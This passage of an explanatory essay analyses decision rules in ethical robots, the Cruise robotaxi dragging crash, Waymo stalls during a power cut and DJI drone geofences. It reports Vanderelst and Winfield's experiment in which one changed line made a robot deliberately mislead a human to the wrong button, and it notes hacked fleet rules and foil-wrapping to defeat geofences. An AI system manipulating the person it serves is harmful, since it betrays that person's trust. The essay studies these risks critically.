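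A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out a similar idea in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where modern robots choose at random between two equally bad outcomes and then stick to that choice.

Dithering also does less harm when the rescuer is fast. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield describes a humanoid rescuer that was still indecisive but saved both robots at risk. In the published experiments with the same type of humanoid, the rescuer's top speed was more than two and a half times that of the robot it had to stop. A rescue robot would rarely be that much faster than a running child.

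### Ranking the person above the robot

Even with only one person at risk, the two-branch rule can produce a bad decision, because it puts any harm to a person above any amount of harm to the robot. Suppose the robot can prevent a slight bump, which scores 1 for the person, only by driving into the hole, which scores 10 for itself. The person's score differs between the two actions, so the robot picks the action with the lower score for the person and destroys itself. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own version of the rule. It cannot, for instance, allow a robot to come a little too close to someone if it would otherwise be destroyed.

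The robot could instead add the scores together and choose the action with the lowest total. The published table cannot show which method is better, because going ahead right has both the lowest score for the person and the lowest total, 8. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains the choice by the combined values. But the methods would give different results if the collision did more damage to the robot. If the robot's score were 7 instead of 4, the total for going ahead right would be 11. A robot that minimised the total would then stand still, for a total of 10, and let the person fall.

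Giving the person's score more weight prevents that. The table below multiplies it by 5 before adding the robot's score. In each row, the robot can keep the person completely safe by destroying itself, which always carries a penalty of 10, or it can do nothing and stay safe itself.

| What happens to the person if the robot does nothing | Person's score | Weighted cost of doing nothing | Strict ranking | Weighted rule |
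|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slight bump | 1 | 5 | Robot destroys itself | Robot stays safe |
| A one-in-ten chance of falling into the hole | 1 on average | 5 | Robot destroys itself | Robot stays safe |
| A certain fall | 10 | 50 | Robot destroys itself | Robot destroys itself |

The weighted rule gives a sensible result for the bump, but under the same rule the robot protects itself and leaves someone with a one-in-ten chance of a possibly fatal fall. Raising the weight to 20 would make the robot save that person, but it would then also destroy itself to prevent bumps. No weight can make the robot treat the two cases differently, because both have a score of 1.

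The scale causes this problem by making a fall only ten times as bad as a bump. If a fall scored 1,000, a one-in-ten chance of one would count as 500 and the robot would act, while the bump would still count as 5. But the robot would still protect itself whenever the chance of a fall was below 1 in 500, because 5 × 1,000 × 0.002 = 10. Somebody has to choose and defend that figure. A strict ranking avoids the choice, but it means losing the robot to prevent a one-in-a-million risk. If three more people are lying elsewhere in the collapsed building, losing the robot puts them at risk too.

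Weights can also bring back Speedy's problem. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes a system that can obey a request, refuse it or offer an alternative. It rates each option under each of Asimov's laws and selects the one with the highest total. When ratings are added together like this, a strong enough concern for self-protection can cancel an order, as it did at the selenium pool.

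Neither rule would let the tracked robot move. Its failsafe has cut the power to both tracks, so no action still available to it would change the danger to the trapped person. Under the two-branch rule, the person is therefore "equally safe" whatever the robot does, and the robot protects itself. A consequence engine can choose only among actions the hardware permits, so a designer who wants the robot to take risks for someone has to change the failsafe as well.

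### A threshold for danger

In their 2017 experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield used a rule between strict ranking and weighting. They placed two Nao humanoids, about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot was the rescuer and the other was a proxy for a person. The arena had two marked locations, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. About once a second, the rescuer's software worked out where the proxy was heading and simulated up to five actions, such as walking to either location or to a point on the proxy's path. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) contrasts this small sample of actions with the e-puck program, which evaluated every action on a grid of possible positions.

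The software turned the proxy's predicted final distance from the dangerous location, d metres, into a safety level between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

If the proxy's safety level was 0.75 or lower, the software scored the action by that level alone. Above 0.75, it treated the proxy as safe and scored the action by the robot's own safety and by whether the action followed an order. Obeying an order counted for more than any gain in the robot's safety.

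In four experiments, the robot followed Asimov's order of priorities. When the proxy stood still and gave no order, the robot abandoned a dangerous destination for the safe one. When the proxy told it aloud to go to the dangerous location, it went. When the proxy walked towards the danger, the robot cut it off, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the proxy was. In the last experiment, the proxy ordered the robot to one location and then walked towards danger at the other. The robot disobeyed at first to stop the proxy, then carried out the order.

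Unlike Speedy, the Nao couldn't stall halfway to a dangerous place, because the order outweighed its self-protection at every distance. The threshold also lets a robot protect itself when the risk to a person is slight. Its weakness is the sudden change at the boundary. The safety level reaches 0.75 at about 36 centimetres. The software ignores any remaining danger to the proxy if it predicts that the proxy will stop at 37 centimetres, and ignores the danger to the robot if it predicts 35. A two-centimetre error in the prediction could decide which of them the robot protects. The researchers chose the shape of the curve arbitrarily, and say that other values gave similar results in their tests.

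### What the formal proof covers

Dennis and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than a series of successful runs. They used model checking, in which a program tests whether a stated property holds in every possible course of events in a system. This requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the pitch with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

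They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because one of the two people fell in with a probability of 71.9%. The other never fell. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its destination, which left the hole between it and the person at risk.

The researchers did prove the narrower claim that a person never fell in if the software registered that the person was in danger and that the robot had a safe path to them. This does not solve the problem of two people at risk, which the robot never faced on the grid. Whenever both people moved towards the hole together, the hole blocked the robot's way to one of them, so there was only one person it could save.

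The far-corner move also reveals a weakness that the paper mentions. The consequence engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad choices later. A person standing near two people and a hole might stay close to them to avoid that outcome.

In a second test, the team checked the decision rule without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides with something, or the robot collides with something. In all 65,536 possible cases, the software chose an action that let the person fall only if every other action did too. It chose an action that let the robot fall only if every other action made the person fall or collide with something, or made the robot fall.

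The second of these results confirms that the rule works as designed and that it would sacrifice the robot to spare someone a collision. Model checking can show that software follows the priorities it was given, but people still have to judge whether those priorities are right. The proof applies to a new program, not the one that ran on the e-pucks. The original program chose actions by a weighted sum of several scores, with the weights set so that danger to a person could rule out an action.

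### How ethical the robot is

Winfield's 2014 post describes the e-puck as "minimally ethical" and does not claim that a moral philosopher would accept it as ethical in a formal sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought the label fair in a limited sense. The robot's choices take into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, which most moral theories treat as at least somewhat important.

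Winfield places his robot in the third of four categories proposed by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest category covers any machine whose use has ethical consequences, such as a knife. The second covers machines designed to be less harmful, such as a blunt plastic knife or a robot that stops when someone walks in front of it. The third covers machines that can reason about ethics, and the fourth covers those that can also make and justify moral judgements. Winfield's robot cannot justify a decision or choose to behave badly, and he calls it an "ethical zombie".

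It also had less to work out than a real rescuer would, because the researchers told it where the hole was and overhead cameras supplied everyone's position. The tracked robot would have to find both the danger and the person through dust, using its own sensors. Winfield told Elektor that a practical ethical robot was still a long way off, partly because it would need accurate sensors. In July 2025 he wrote that there were still no ethical robots outside research and that none seemed likely for some years.

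### One changed line of code

By then he also doubted whether anyone should build them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had shown how easily a helpful robot can be turned against the person it serves. They adapted the Nao software to a guessing game with two large buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. The robot knew which was right, but the proxy human did not. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one. Its software assumed that the proxy would go wherever the robot pointed.

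The software predicted where each action would leave the two players and gave each player a higher score the farther they would be from the wrong button. The researchers produced three different robots by changing the single line that combined these scores.

| Version | What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
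| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

To help someone, a robot has to predict what they will do and what would harm them, and it needs the same predictions to cause harm deliberately. In a revised version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe three ways such a robot could end up causing harm. A manufacturer could hide rules that exploit customers. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, someone could hack the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about letting safety-critical robots make ethical decisions at all. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea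 after all*, Winfield says that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The experiment supports the claim that the change is easy to make, but the conclusion about driverless cars goes further than the evidence. A car without ethical rules already has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, so an attacker could misuse those predictions too. The authors reply that explicit rules reduce the car's behaviour to a few lines, making it a much easier target. Those lines are also easier for an inspector to check. Dennis and colleagues could verify their decision rule only because they had separated it from the rest of the robot.

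Vanderelst and Winfield also considered making a robot confirm its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check would disable the robot. In the 2018 version, the robot would keep working with only its ethical rules disabled. If the tracked robot lost its radio link under the rubble and could not complete the check, the earlier design would stop it beside the person under the beam, while the later one would let it drive past them and continue its search.

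## Robotaxis whose safe stop put people in danger

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to take over when a sensor fails or the car hits something, so its software has to bring it to a stop. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that J3016 is not presented as a safety standard. A car that stops in the middle of a junction can meet the definition even if an ambulance is stuck behind it.

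### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

Stopping in the lane is quick and needs little more than working brakes, but it leaves the car as an obstacle in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must still be able to steer, detect what is around it and find the kerb.

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, used five "degraded states" to decide how a faulty car should stop, based on what it could still do. In the two mildest, the car finished its shift or its current trip. In the third, it pulled over at the side of the road. In the fourth, it had lost part of its main driving system, so it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, it had lost that system completely and braked quickly to a stop in its lane.

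According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. If it hit a person with its front, it was supposed to make an emergency stop and remain there. A side impact could lead to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved to the lane nearest the kerb. Presumably the designers reasoned that a person struck by the side of the car would be beside it and out of its path.

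### The crash on 2 October 2023

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of its worst crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not examine the company's safety practices as a whole.

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both set off. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table start from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

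| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h (21.7 mph) | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres from the point of impact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h (19.1 mph) |
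| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 30 km/h (18.6 mph) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Rising to 12 km/h (7.7 mph) |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement and traction control intervenes | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 6 metres (20 feet) further on | 0 |

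The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The wheel-speed check, meant to detect trouble with the car, limited the dragging even though nothing in the car had broken. Without it, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent says the check triggered an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that it put the car into a degraded state in which it was meant to slow gradually, and the car took another three seconds to halt.

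Exponent concluded that the robotaxi's first impact with the woman might have been unavoidable even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The robotaxi could have avoided her completely by requesting full braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before that impact, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. The conclusion would be more convincing for a human driver, who typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

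Koopman also criticises how the robotaxi approached the crosswalk. It accelerated the whole time the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### A wrong location and a rule that relied on it

The robotaxi tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Tracking then became intermittent, and the software last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then the car's own body hid all but one raised leg from its lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. The collision software used these poor tracking data to locate the impact, and placed her at the side of the car instead of in front.

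Cruise's software stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect what the car did next, because after a collision the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person. Its mistake about her position did affect the car's response. After the impact, a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither identified nor tracked them.

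A separate flaw in the stopping rule was that it let the car move based on a single uncertain estimate. The software had registered a collision with something it had to treat as a person, but it no longer had a reliable position for that person. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise suggests waiting for remote confirmation after any crash with a pedestrian. Such a rule would have kept the car still even though the software had her position wrong.

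A map error also contributed. The robotaxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to go. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, but only because it was already in the required lane, not because moving was dangerous.

### What the recall changed

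Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. It did not explain in the recall filing whether the new software located people better or was more cautious when it could not locate them. Greater caution would protect against more kinds of error. Cruise also did not mention the late braking, which came from other parts of the driving software, when it described the remedy.

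In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One event in that distance is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about one in a million miles to one in 200 million.

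The claim about a first injury is also hard to reconcile with a later count. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025) that lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, but does not date them all. NHTSA had opened the investigation to find out whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, a broader question than the recall addressed. It closed the investigation partly because Cruise had gone out of business.

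Outsiders had trouble judging the stopping rule because Cruise was slow to describe what the car had done. Staff showed regulators a video of the crash the next day but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted some showings. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof of intent to mislead. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss General Motors' own.

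### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

Waiting for a remote worker would probably have prevented the dragging, but two years later, robotaxis taking the same precaution blocked streets across San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. Traffic lights went out, and many robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped in the road. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

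Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

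A backlog like this grows quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. The stopped cars also hold up others, which may then need help too. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car.

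Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The number of cars may be lower, because one car could have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

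City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

Waymo told Fortune (2025) that most active trips had finished before the cars returned to depots or pulled over, and that it had worked closely with city officials throughout. Koopman told the magazine that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right, since each car did what its designers intended. Stanford CIS adds that robotaxis were blocking one another, so workers might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

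Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. It is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also says it has changed how it prioritises problems and given its hotline staff more training.

Information about a power cut could help because a car may wrongly identify a signal as dark. Suppose its cameras mistake a working light for a dark one once in 10,000 times, and that on a normal day one signal in 5,000 is dark. About a third of "dark" readings would then be wrong, and a car that acted on one might drive through a red light, so a remote check makes sense. But in a district where 90% of signals have lost power, only about one "dark" reading in 90,000 would be wrong, so the check adds almost nothing. The danger is that the car relies on an outdated report after the power has returned.

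Waymo's account of the power cut also cites more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety". It gives no crash rates, and even a low average rate per mile would not be enough to show that the cars are safe. A stalled car that delays an ambulance may never appear in crash statistics, even if the patient dies. An average also doesn't reflect the risk that hundreds of cars will fail on the same evening. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports fears that stalled robotaxis could impede evacuations or emergency crews after a major earthquake.

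### Emergency crews and California's new rules

Robotaxis had obstructed emergency crews before the power cut. According to Koopman, Cruise's relations with San Francisco were tense over such incidents before the 2023 crash. That summer, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and the state asked Cruise to scale back operations.

Some robotaxis cause trouble by continuing to drive. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo that tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic so officers could clear debris from a motorway. Officers had to block it with their vehicles. Another Waymo drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint. A rule that made robotaxis stop less often would not have helped in either case.

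Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of such interference and demanded that manufacturers solve it. Also in July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) covered a city supervisor's proposal to fine the companies.

By then California had adopted stricter rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set out on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic boundary around an incident, much like the location locks on some drones. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area, and its other cars may not enter. Companies must answer emergency crews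 within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override so that crews can move a car themselves, and report when their cars become immobilised.

The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since the same date, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). The motor vehicle department can restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, and suspend its permit if its cars violate a boundary.

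The 30-second rule addresses the worst of the hotline delays, if companies employ enough people to meet it during a disaster. The two-minute rule is less certain to work, because it sets a deadline for the manufacturer's instruction, and a car waiting for confirmation or stuck behind another robotaxi may be unable to obey. If officials had closed the part of San Francisco without power, hundreds of cars would have had to leave through dark junctions. A manual override is more useful for a single stalled car, but Waymo and the city agreed at the hearing that emergency crews already spent too much time moving robotaxis.

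### What a car needs to know before it moves

After a collision, the most important information is whether anyone is under the car or touching it. Suppose that standing in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash from behind, and that driving off with someone underneath would do about as much harm as that crash. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. If the software correctly estimates a 95% chance that the collision was a side impact, and a person is under the car in one in ten of the cases where it wasn't, the chance that someone is underneath is 1 in 200. That is five times the limit, so the car should stay still until a camera, a sensor under the floor or a remote worker can confirm that nobody is there.

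At a dark traffic light, the car has not hit anyone and its sensors cover the junction. It can cross slowly in turn or pull in at the kerb, and both are usually safer than blocking the junction. The danger of waiting also depends on things the car's sensors may not detect, such as a fire engine two streets away or 50 other robotaxis waiting for the same remote staff, so the company has to supply that information. If the company can tell the car that an answer will take 20 minutes, the car can clear the junction while it waits. Some robots that freeze in crowds have a similar problem, because they treat standing still as harmless wherever they are.

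An order to leave an area shouldn't override the rule for collisions. On 2 October, firefighters found the woman pinned under the robotaxi. If officials had drawn an emergency boundary around the junction under the new rules, the robotaxi would have had to stay where it was despite the instruction to drive away.

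## Drones locked out of areas where rescuers needed them

The electronic boundary that Californian officials can now send to robotaxis works much like a geofence, a virtual fence that keeps a drone out of an area. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, introduced geofences around airports in 2013 and later added other sensitive places. The fences also stopped police and fire crews who had permission to fly there. In January 2025 DJI replaced the fences with warnings on most of its drones in the United States, days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

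### How the lock works

A drone calculates its position from satellite signals, and its software compares that position with a stored map. For a circular zone, the software only has to check whether the drone's distance from the centre is less than the radius. For an irregular zone, it can draw a line from the drone to a point far outside the zone and count how many times the line crosses the boundary; if the number is odd, the drone is inside.

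A DJI drone would not take off inside a locked zone. If it reached the edge of one in flight, it slowed down and hovered, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. To stay outside, a drone has to start braking before it reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and slowing by 5 metres per second every second needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, the software should begin braking 27.5 metres from the boundary.

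Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister in The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* that a pilot could get round the lock and fly anywhere by disabling the satellite receiver or wrapping it in tin foil. The lock stopped working when the drone lost its satellite signal, unlike the boiler described earlier, which shuts its gas valves when a signal disappears. DJI could have grounded every drone without a signal, but then rescuers could not have flown one inside a collapsed building, where satellite reception is poor.

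### Unlocking a zone

Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* (2021) explains that what a pilot had to do depended on the type of zone. Warning zones needed no unlocking. In an authorisation zone, a pilot with a verified DJI account could remove the lock without waiting for anyone. In a restricted zone, the pilot needed special permission from DJI.

A fire crew that wanted to search beside an airport therefore often needed approval from both DJI and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace. The FAA could approve a flight almost instantly through an automated system. For DJI's approval, an organisation first had to verify its account with a form on headed paper. Propeller's *Setting Up Your DJI Fly Safe Portal* says that account setup took about an hour and was needed only once. The crew then selected the zone on a map, entered the times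 and the reason for the flight, and uploaded the FAA's permission, according to Propeller's *Unlocking Airspace Through DJI Fly Safe*. Someone at DJI reviewed every application. Welsh said that the company tried to work around the clock and answer within an hour.

The approval came as a digital licence. To use it, the pilot had to log in with the account that had requested it, download the licence from DJI's server, copy it to the drone and enable it. DJI told pilots to do this in advance if the site had no internet connection. That is difficult for rescue crews, who rarely know in advance where they will have to fly.

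Public agencies could ask for broader permission. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* offers agencies in Colorado a template letter asking DJI to lift geofencing for all their drones statewide. In return, the agency confirms that its pilots hold FAA certificates and coordinate flights in controlled airspace. DJI also had a "qualified entities" programme for public-safety users, but Wayne Baker, DJI's director of public safety integration, told Hollister that pilots still ran into problems when they went to another area or changed logins.

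### DJI's reasons for removing it

On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its restricted zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot, who then decides whether to fly (DJI, 2025). DJI had made the same change in Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024 and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The rest of the EU followed in January 2025. Britain also received the update in January 2024, but DJI reportedly kept mandatory no-fly zones around UK airports (The Verge, *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*).

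One of DJI's reasons for removing the lock was that its old map followed an international standard for the airspace around airports and did not always match the FAA's map. That is a good reason to replace the map, but DJI could have replaced it and kept the lock.

DJI also argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never required geofencing. Hollister asked whether regulators hadn't required it because DJI, the largest manufacturer, already provided it. Welsh rejected this but said that regulators had "never really espoused an opinion one way or another". If so, their silence is not evidence against locks. DJI also said that the system had always been an educational tool and not a means of enforcement, which is hard to accept because the system could stop a drone from taking off.

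The strongest reason was the delay to rescuers, although the evidence comes almost entirely from DJI. Welsh said the company often heard from firefighters who lost "precious minutes or hours" unlocking their drones when they went to help a neighbouring agency. Baker said police and fire agencies sometimes met restrictions daily or weekly, and gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. Neither man named an agency, a date or a place, and Welsh said he could not discuss individual requests because of privacy.

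Hollister asked whether anyone had died or been hurt because DJI was slow to unlock a zone. Baker knew of no such case, but said it was reasonable to infer that a delay had reduced someone's chances. The inference is plausible, since even the hour DJI aimed for is a long time for a child in freezing rain. The Colorado letter supports DJI's account that agencies had to ask the company for access, but it does not show that any mission started late.

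### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades Fire began, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) says that he flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft that collects water from lakes or the sea, and made a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in its left wing.

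The two crew members landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for four days. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced Akemann to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine, and $147,000 in restitution.

Hollister, in *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*, and the aviation news service AIN (2025) identify the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, though the Justice Department's statement does not give its make or model. DJI told The Verge that it had given the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping details, which fits that identification.

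The flight was illegal because the FAA had temporarily banned drones near the fires. It is less clear whether the drone had a working lock. NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025) reports that Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. Welsh said there had been a zone over the fires, but pilots could unlock it themselves because firefighters often need to fly drones there too.

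Even that lock would have worked only on a drone that had downloaded the latest temporary restrictions. DJI had supplied these since 2015 and, according to Fortune (2015), they would keep its drones away from places such as forest fires. But a pilot who never connected to the internet would not receive them. Neither the Justice Department's statement nor Courthouse News' report of the sentencing mentions a lock, so it is unclear from them whether this drone had the update.

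DJI's change took effect in the United States four days after the crash, so the change cannot have caused it. The crash also doesn't prove that locks are useless, since this drone may never have received one. But it does illustrate a weakness Welsh pointed out, that a hard lock over a fire would stop firefighters who keep their drones up to date but not onlookers who don't.

### Careless pilots

The best argument for locks is that most pilots who stray into a forbidden area mean no harm. According to his lawyer, Akemann only wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down. Welsh said a lock could never stop a "bad actor" but did keep new pilots out of certain areas. A lock is most likely to help those pilots, because they may not know the rules and are unlikely to use foil to get around it.

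A warning works only if the pilot pays attention to it. DroneXL (2025) reports on a man who photographed Space Force facilities at Cape Canaveral from a drone and told officials he had received no alerts, although the drone's logs showed several. In another case, the Justice Department alleged that a pilot flew at the Boston Marathon even though his controller had warned him he was in a restricted zone.

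Locks can also make pilots less careful. In September 2025 a man flew a drone near a federal building in Portland, Oregon, inside a temporary no-fly area. His lawyer told the court that he had believed his Chinese-made drone, whose brand isn't named, would not operate there (Haub, 2025, *Sentencing Letter*). Akemann's lawyers made a similar claim. Lawyers asking for a light sentence have a reason to say this, but if it's true, these pilots relied on the lock instead of checking the FAA's notices, which is dangerous when a lock works only some of the time.

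It is unclear from figures published in 2026 whether removing the locks led to more careless flights. *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports that the US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, more than the 125 in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of them were at the Palisades and Eaton fires, which both started before DJI removed the locks. The other 34 are still almost twice the earlier average of 18 a year, but the number of fires varies from year to year, and crews may have watched more closely for drones after the collision.

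### One rescue call under three designs

In a hypothetical search for a girl missing in sleet near an airport, a crew from a neighbouring county arrives with a thermal-camera drone, and the FAA approves the flight at once. If the drone has a hard lock, the search from the air still starts 75 minutes late, because the crew needs 5 minutes to write an unlock request, an hour to get an answer and 10 minutes to load the licence. The delay is longer if the crew lacks a verified account or an internet connection.

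A crew that already has credentials for the lock can take off immediately, provided that the licence covers this county and the pilot is using the right account. If one crew in ten fails to meet these conditions, the average delay across all crews is 7.5 minutes, but each crew that fails waits 75 minutes.

A warning causes no delay, but a hobbyist can ignore it and take off. Suppose each stray drone keeps the rescue helicopter away for 30 minutes. The warning would then cause more delay than the credentials only if it let in an extra stray drone on more than one call in four, and more delay than the hard lock only if it let in an average of more than 2.5 per call. If delay were all that mattered, the hard lock would be the worst of the three. The main reason for any lock is therefore to prevent collisions, because a drone that hits a helicopter's windscreen could kill the crew.

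| | Hard lock | Lock with prior credentials | Warning with remote identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who waits | Any crew that has not unlocked the zone | A crew outside its area or using the wrong account | Aircraft that must keep clear of a stray drone |
| Who can misuse it | A pilot who blocks the satellite signal | The same pilot, or anyone who obtains an agency's drone and login | Any pilot who ignores the warning |
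| Who answers for the result | The pilot for an illegal flight, but nobody clearly for a delay | The agency that vouched for the pilot | The pilot, if the police can find them |

Under the hard lock, it is difficult to say who is responsible for a delay. If the girl dies during those 75 minutes, the FAA will have approved the flight, the crew will have followed every step, and the manufacturer will have answered within its one-hour target. The credentials make responsibility clearer, because an agency has promised in writing that its pilots are competent and will coordinate their flights.

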